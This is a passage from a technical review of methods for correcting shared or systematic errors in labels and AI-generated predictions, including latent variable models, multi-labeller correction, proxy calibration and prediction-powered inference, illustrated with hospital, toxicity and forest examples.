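| Based on latent health | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |

The gap almost disappears with the latent score. But the number of chronic conditions is one of the eight measures that define latent health, so this is not an independent test. A person who rarely sees a doctor tends to have low costs and few recorded conditions, and both may raise the model's estimate of that person's health. In the linear hospital example, if three labels all contained 0.5M, the latent value would be T + 0.5M and the weight on X2 would remain 0.25.

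A latent variable model can also let a patient's group affect one measure directly. When Boeschoten and colleagues let race affect costs directly, they estimated that White patients cost 22% more than equally healthy Black patients. They repeated the analysis for the other seven measures. Each estimate depends on other measures being comparable between the groups, yet all eight differed from zero, including the one for chronic conditions.

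A developer could use the same approach for hospitals. If X2 predicts the hospital's severity score but not two other measures of illness, the developer can model the link as error in the score. But the developer must know that at least one measure is unaffected by the hospital. Otherwise, the hospital could affect all the measures equally, and this would look the same as a real difference in health.

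### Correcting with three or more imperfect labels

Egami and Shin use a similar idea for categorical labels. They aim to correct a later regression, such as one that relates a text's tone to where it appeared.

Three labellers, whether people or AI models, who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: how common the true category is, plus each labeller's true positive rate and false positive rate. If the labellers' errors are independent, and we know that at least one labeller says yes more often to true cases than to false ones, the seven shares determine all the unknowns.

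The method then rescales each label:

M = (label − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For a labeller with rates of 90% and 20%, a yes becomes 1.14 and a no becomes −0.29. The rescaled labels average exactly 1 for true cases (0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29) and exactly 0 for false ones. With three labels, the method combines them as

M1·M2 + M1·M3 + M2·M3 − 2·M1·M2·M3

This combination still has the right average if the estimated rates are wrong for one labeller but right for the other two. The researcher uses it in place of the true value in the regression. Its value for a single case can be negative or greater than 1, so it does not classify individual cases. A developer could in principle use it to train a simple predictive model, since the method also covers logistic regressions whose outcome is the uncertain variable.

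Egami and Shin allow the error rates to depend on recorded features of each text, such as its length or difficulty. All labellers may then do worse on difficult texts, as long as their errors are independent among texts with the same features.

A statistical model that combines several labellers' answers cannot correct a mistake they all make on the same texts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and every labeller also marks the same 80 harmless comments as toxic because of their slang. Their other errors are independent. However many labellers there are, the model will estimate that 28% of the comments are toxic, and the answers will fit it perfectly. Recording which comments contain slang would solve the problem only if slang caused different labellers to make mistakes on different comments.

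The method can detect some partial sharing of error. Four labellers give 15 independent figures for nine unknowns, so a researcher can check whether the model fits, and can also repeat the analysis with different sets of three labels and compare the results. Egami and Shin warn that passing these checks does not prove independence. They recommend choosing labellers with different sources of error and treating related ones, such as two models from the GPT family, as a single group. The method then needs three such groups.

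A simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements estimated how their tone differed between Facebook and television. The true coefficient was 1.314. A regression that used the majority vote of the three best labels was off by 0.186 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 1.8% of 500 runs. With the new method, the average error was 0.002 and the intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of runs. The simulated labels had independent errors by design, so these results show how well the method works when its main assumption holds.

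A second test used real labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4 for 1,412 online complaints in China. The regression tested whether officials were less likely to report a complaint upwards if it accused the prefecture's government of wrongdoing. The coefficient was −1.04 with experts' labels, −0.84 with the new method, and between −1.87 and −0.39 with a single AI model's labels. In repeated samples of the complaints, the new method's 95% intervals contained the experts' figure 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for the single models. Two of the three sets of labels came from GPT models, which may partly explain why the new method fell short of 95%.

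### Calibrating with measurements that the bias does not affect

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that some extra measurements respond to the true outcome but not to the bias in the recorded one. For instance, an understaffed county office may under-report flood damage, but its staffing does not affect satellite images of the flooded area. The paper calls such measurements proxies, though they are not proxy labels in the sense used so far.

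In their simplest model, the recorded outcome is the true outcome plus a fixed amount, α, in the cases that the bias affects. The method estimates α in three steps:

1. A neural network summarises the extra measurements and background information, such as a county's population, in a few numbers. These numbers stand for the real event, and the network does not see the recorded outcome.
2. A second network compares the recorded outcome with this summary and gives each case a score for bias.
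3. The method matches each case that has a high bias score with low-scoring cases that have similar summaries. The average difference between their recorded outcomes is the estimate of α.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on data from two randomised trials, one of job training and one of health insurance in Oregon. They added a known bias to the recorded outcomes but not to the extra measurements. The table shows the range of average estimates across settings.

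| Data | Estimates when α = 1 | Estimates when α = 5 | Estimates when α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.7 to 1.3 | 3.6 to 4.8 | 7.6 to 9.2 |
| Job training | 1.5 to 1.7 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 6.5 to 7.6 |
| Oregon health insurance | 1.7 to 1.9 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 7.5 to 7.8 |

The Oregon estimates are at least 69% too high for the smallest bias and more than 20% too low for the largest, although the paper describes them as accurate. The second step may cause some of the overestimation. The network uses the recorded outcome to score a case, so an outcome that is high by chance can look biased. If the network sorted cases only by random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of the upper and lower halves would differ by about 1.6 even without any bias.

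If the bias also affects the extra measurements, the method will miss part or all of it. Suppose a thorough hospital has M = 1 and another has M = −1, and their severity scores for equally ill patients differ by 1 on average. The developer matches patients on another measurement, T + dM, where T is the true value. In each matched pair, the patient at the thorough hospital has a T that is lower by 2d, so the recorded scores differ by only 1 − 2d on average. The method finds half the bias when d = 0.25 and none of it when d = 0.5.

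The method can also treat a real difference as bias if the extra measurements miss part of the outcome. Vishnubhatla and colleagues applied it to property damage from US disasters between 2016 and 2023, using satellite data on changes in land cover. Flooding the same amount of land does more financial damage where houses are expensive. If the summary from the first step doesn't fully reflect house prices, the method will treat some of that extra damage as a reporting error.

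Nobody knows the true damage in this case study, so it can't show whether the method works. The researchers also took the absolute value of each county's estimate, so random differences would appear as bias even if every county reported accurately. According to the paper's text, bias was greatest for floods, but a figure caption gives wildfires.

### Reweighting labels and allowing for past decisions

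A developer who knows the true rates in two groups can reweight the labels to match them. In the earlier example of comments with and without slang, the true rate of toxicity was 20% in both groups, but the recorded rates were 44% with slang and 24% without. Giving positive labels a weight of 0.32 for comments with slang and 0.79 for comments without it brings both weighted rates down to 20%. A model trained with these weights no longer learns that slang in general predicts toxicity.

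But the weights do not identify which labels are wrong. Comments that are really toxic lose as much weight as those that annotators misread. If one slang word caused most of the mistakes, the model would still learn to associate that word with toxicity. The developer also needs to know the true rates. Wrongly assuming that they are equal could introduce a new error.

Past decisions also cause problems when they change both the outcome and how well the hospital records it. Suppose a disease would develop in 20% of patients without a care programme and in 10% with it. The hospital monitors patients in the programme more closely, so it detects 90% of their cases but only half of the cases among other patients. The recorded rates are then 9% in the programme and 10% outside it, so the programme seems to have almost no effect even though it halves the risk.

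Guerdan and colleagues proposed a correction for such cases. It uses separate error rates for people who received the treatment and people who did not. In this example, the corrected rates are 10%/0.5 = 20% and 9%/0.9 = 10%. It also reweights the patients so that each group represents everyone, because doctors may have chosen sicker people for the programme. This requires data on everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

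The correction also assumes that, within each group, the chance of a recording error depends only on the true outcome. If thorough hospitals detect more cases than others within the same programme, correcting with a single error rate can't remove the difference, and the model can still learn it from X2.

### Removing the influence of a known source

Lee-St. John and colleagues propose another remedy for developers who know where each record came from. They call it the "Metadata-Adversarial" strategy, and it has three steps:

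1. Train a model without the labels to summarise the predictors in a few components, and include source identifiers, such as the hospital's name or a sensor's number, among its inputs. This should encourage the model to put the source's influence into a component of its own.
2. Find the component that correlates with the identifiers.
3. Train the final model on the labels with this component included, then set its weight to zero when making predictions.

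The final model needs to be trained with the component included so that other predictors don't substitute for it. In the linear example, suppose the component equals M exactly. The best weights for predicting the label are then 0.5 on X1, 0.5 on M and zero on X2, because X2 adds nothing once M is included. Setting the weight on M to zero after training leaves 0.5·X1, which contains no hospital error. If the developer had left M out of training, X2 would have received its usual weight of 0.25.

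The procedure remains untested. The simulation in the paper does not include source identifiers or errors that the predictors share with the label.

Other methods train the model to ignore the source. Developers train a second model to predict the hospital from the first model's predictions, and they train the first model both to match the labels and to make the second model inaccurate. They need the hospital's name only during training. In the linear example, this means requiring the predictions to be uncorrelated with M.

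The table compares the mean squared error on the true value in three situations. In the first, X1 is free of hospital error. In the second, X1 contains 0.5M. In the third, X1 is free of hospital error, but thorough hospitals have sicker patients, so T contains 0.5M in addition to its usual variation.

| Model | X1 free of hospital error | X1 contains hospital error | Hospitals differ in illness |
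|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with X1 and X2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| M included in training, then given zero weight | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| M first separated from every predictor, then removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| X1 and X2, with predictions uncorrelated with M | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The second row shows a simple version of the metadata procedure that keeps the original predictors, so the predictions still contain some hospital error if X1 does. The full procedure is meant to produce the third row, where the components that represent illness no longer contain M.

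In the third situation, removing everything that varies with the hospital also removes real differences in illness. The full procedure and the method that ignores the source therefore do worse than the ordinary model, because they give every hospital the same average prediction even though some hospitals have sicker patients. The simple version does better because X1 still contains some of the real difference.

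Lee-St. John and colleagues recommend using identifiers that ideally have no relation to the outcome. A sensor's serial number may meet this condition if staff pick up whichever sensor is free. A hospital's name usually doesn't, because hospitals treat different kinds of patients. A scanner's ID may not either, if staff send severely injured patients to a particular machine.

To keep the real differences between hospitals, a developer could require predictions to be unrelated to the hospital only among patients with the same recorded severity. But of two such patients, the one at the more thorough hospital is probably healthier, so an accurate model should give that patient a lower score.

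Held-out labels from the same hospitals can't settle the choice between these methods, because they would favour the ordinary model in all three situations.

### When predictions become data

Researchers increasingly use a model's predictions as data in later studies. For example, the land-cover data in the disaster study come from a model that classifies satellite images. If the prediction errors are related to another variable in the study, the analysis can be wrong even when the predictions are mostly accurate.

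Suppose a charity pays 100 randomly chosen villages to protect natural forest, and another 100 villages serve as controls. Natural forest covers 40% of the land in both groups at the end, so the payments had no effect on it. But the paid villages have planted eucalyptus on another 10% of their land, and a satellite map classifies half of these plantations as natural forest. The map therefore shows 45% natural forest in the paid villages and 40% in the others. The estimated effect of five percentage points is entirely due to misclassification, even though the map classifies at least 95% of the land correctly in both groups.

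Randomisation makes the two groups of villages similar before the payments start. It doesn't prevent the payments from changing how often the map is wrong. In general, when the predicted variable is the outcome of a simple regression, the estimated effect of a variable D is off by

Cov(prediction error, D) / Var(D)

Egami and Shin note that the bias can be substantial even when an AI model labels more than 90% of cases correctly.

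The errors are shared in the strict sense if two variables in the study come from the same images. Suppose haze makes one model underestimate forest cover and another underestimate crop yields. Districts with more haze will then seem to have less forest and lower yields, and a researcher who runs a regression may conclude that forests increase crop yields.

Reference labels make it possible to correct such estimates without assumptions about how the model errs. One group of methods, which includes design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, first uses the predictions for all cases and then adds a correction from a sample with reference labels. For an average, the formula is

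average prediction for all cases + average of (reference label − prediction) in the sample

In the forest example, the researchers could send surveyors to 30 randomly chosen villages in each group. In the paid villages, the surveyors would find on average five percentage points less natural forest than the map shows, while in the others their average would match the map. Correcting for this error would bring the estimated effect close to zero. The method is valid even when the predictions are poor, but better predictions make the result more precise.

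To weight the sample correctly, the researchers must know each village's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero for every village. If they surveyed only unpaid villages, they would find no error in the map to correct.

In the study of Chinese complaints, Egami and Shin also tested design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels, about a third of the total. It gave a coefficient of −1.28, compared with the experts' −1.04, and its intervals contained the experts' figure in 98% of the repeated samples. They also describe how to combine the two approaches: the estimate from several imperfect labels replaces the predictions, and the reference labels correct its remaining error. The combination stays valid even if the imperfect labels share errors.

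However, either correction would be too small if the reference labels contained the same error, for example because the surveyors in the forest study had consulted the satellite map.
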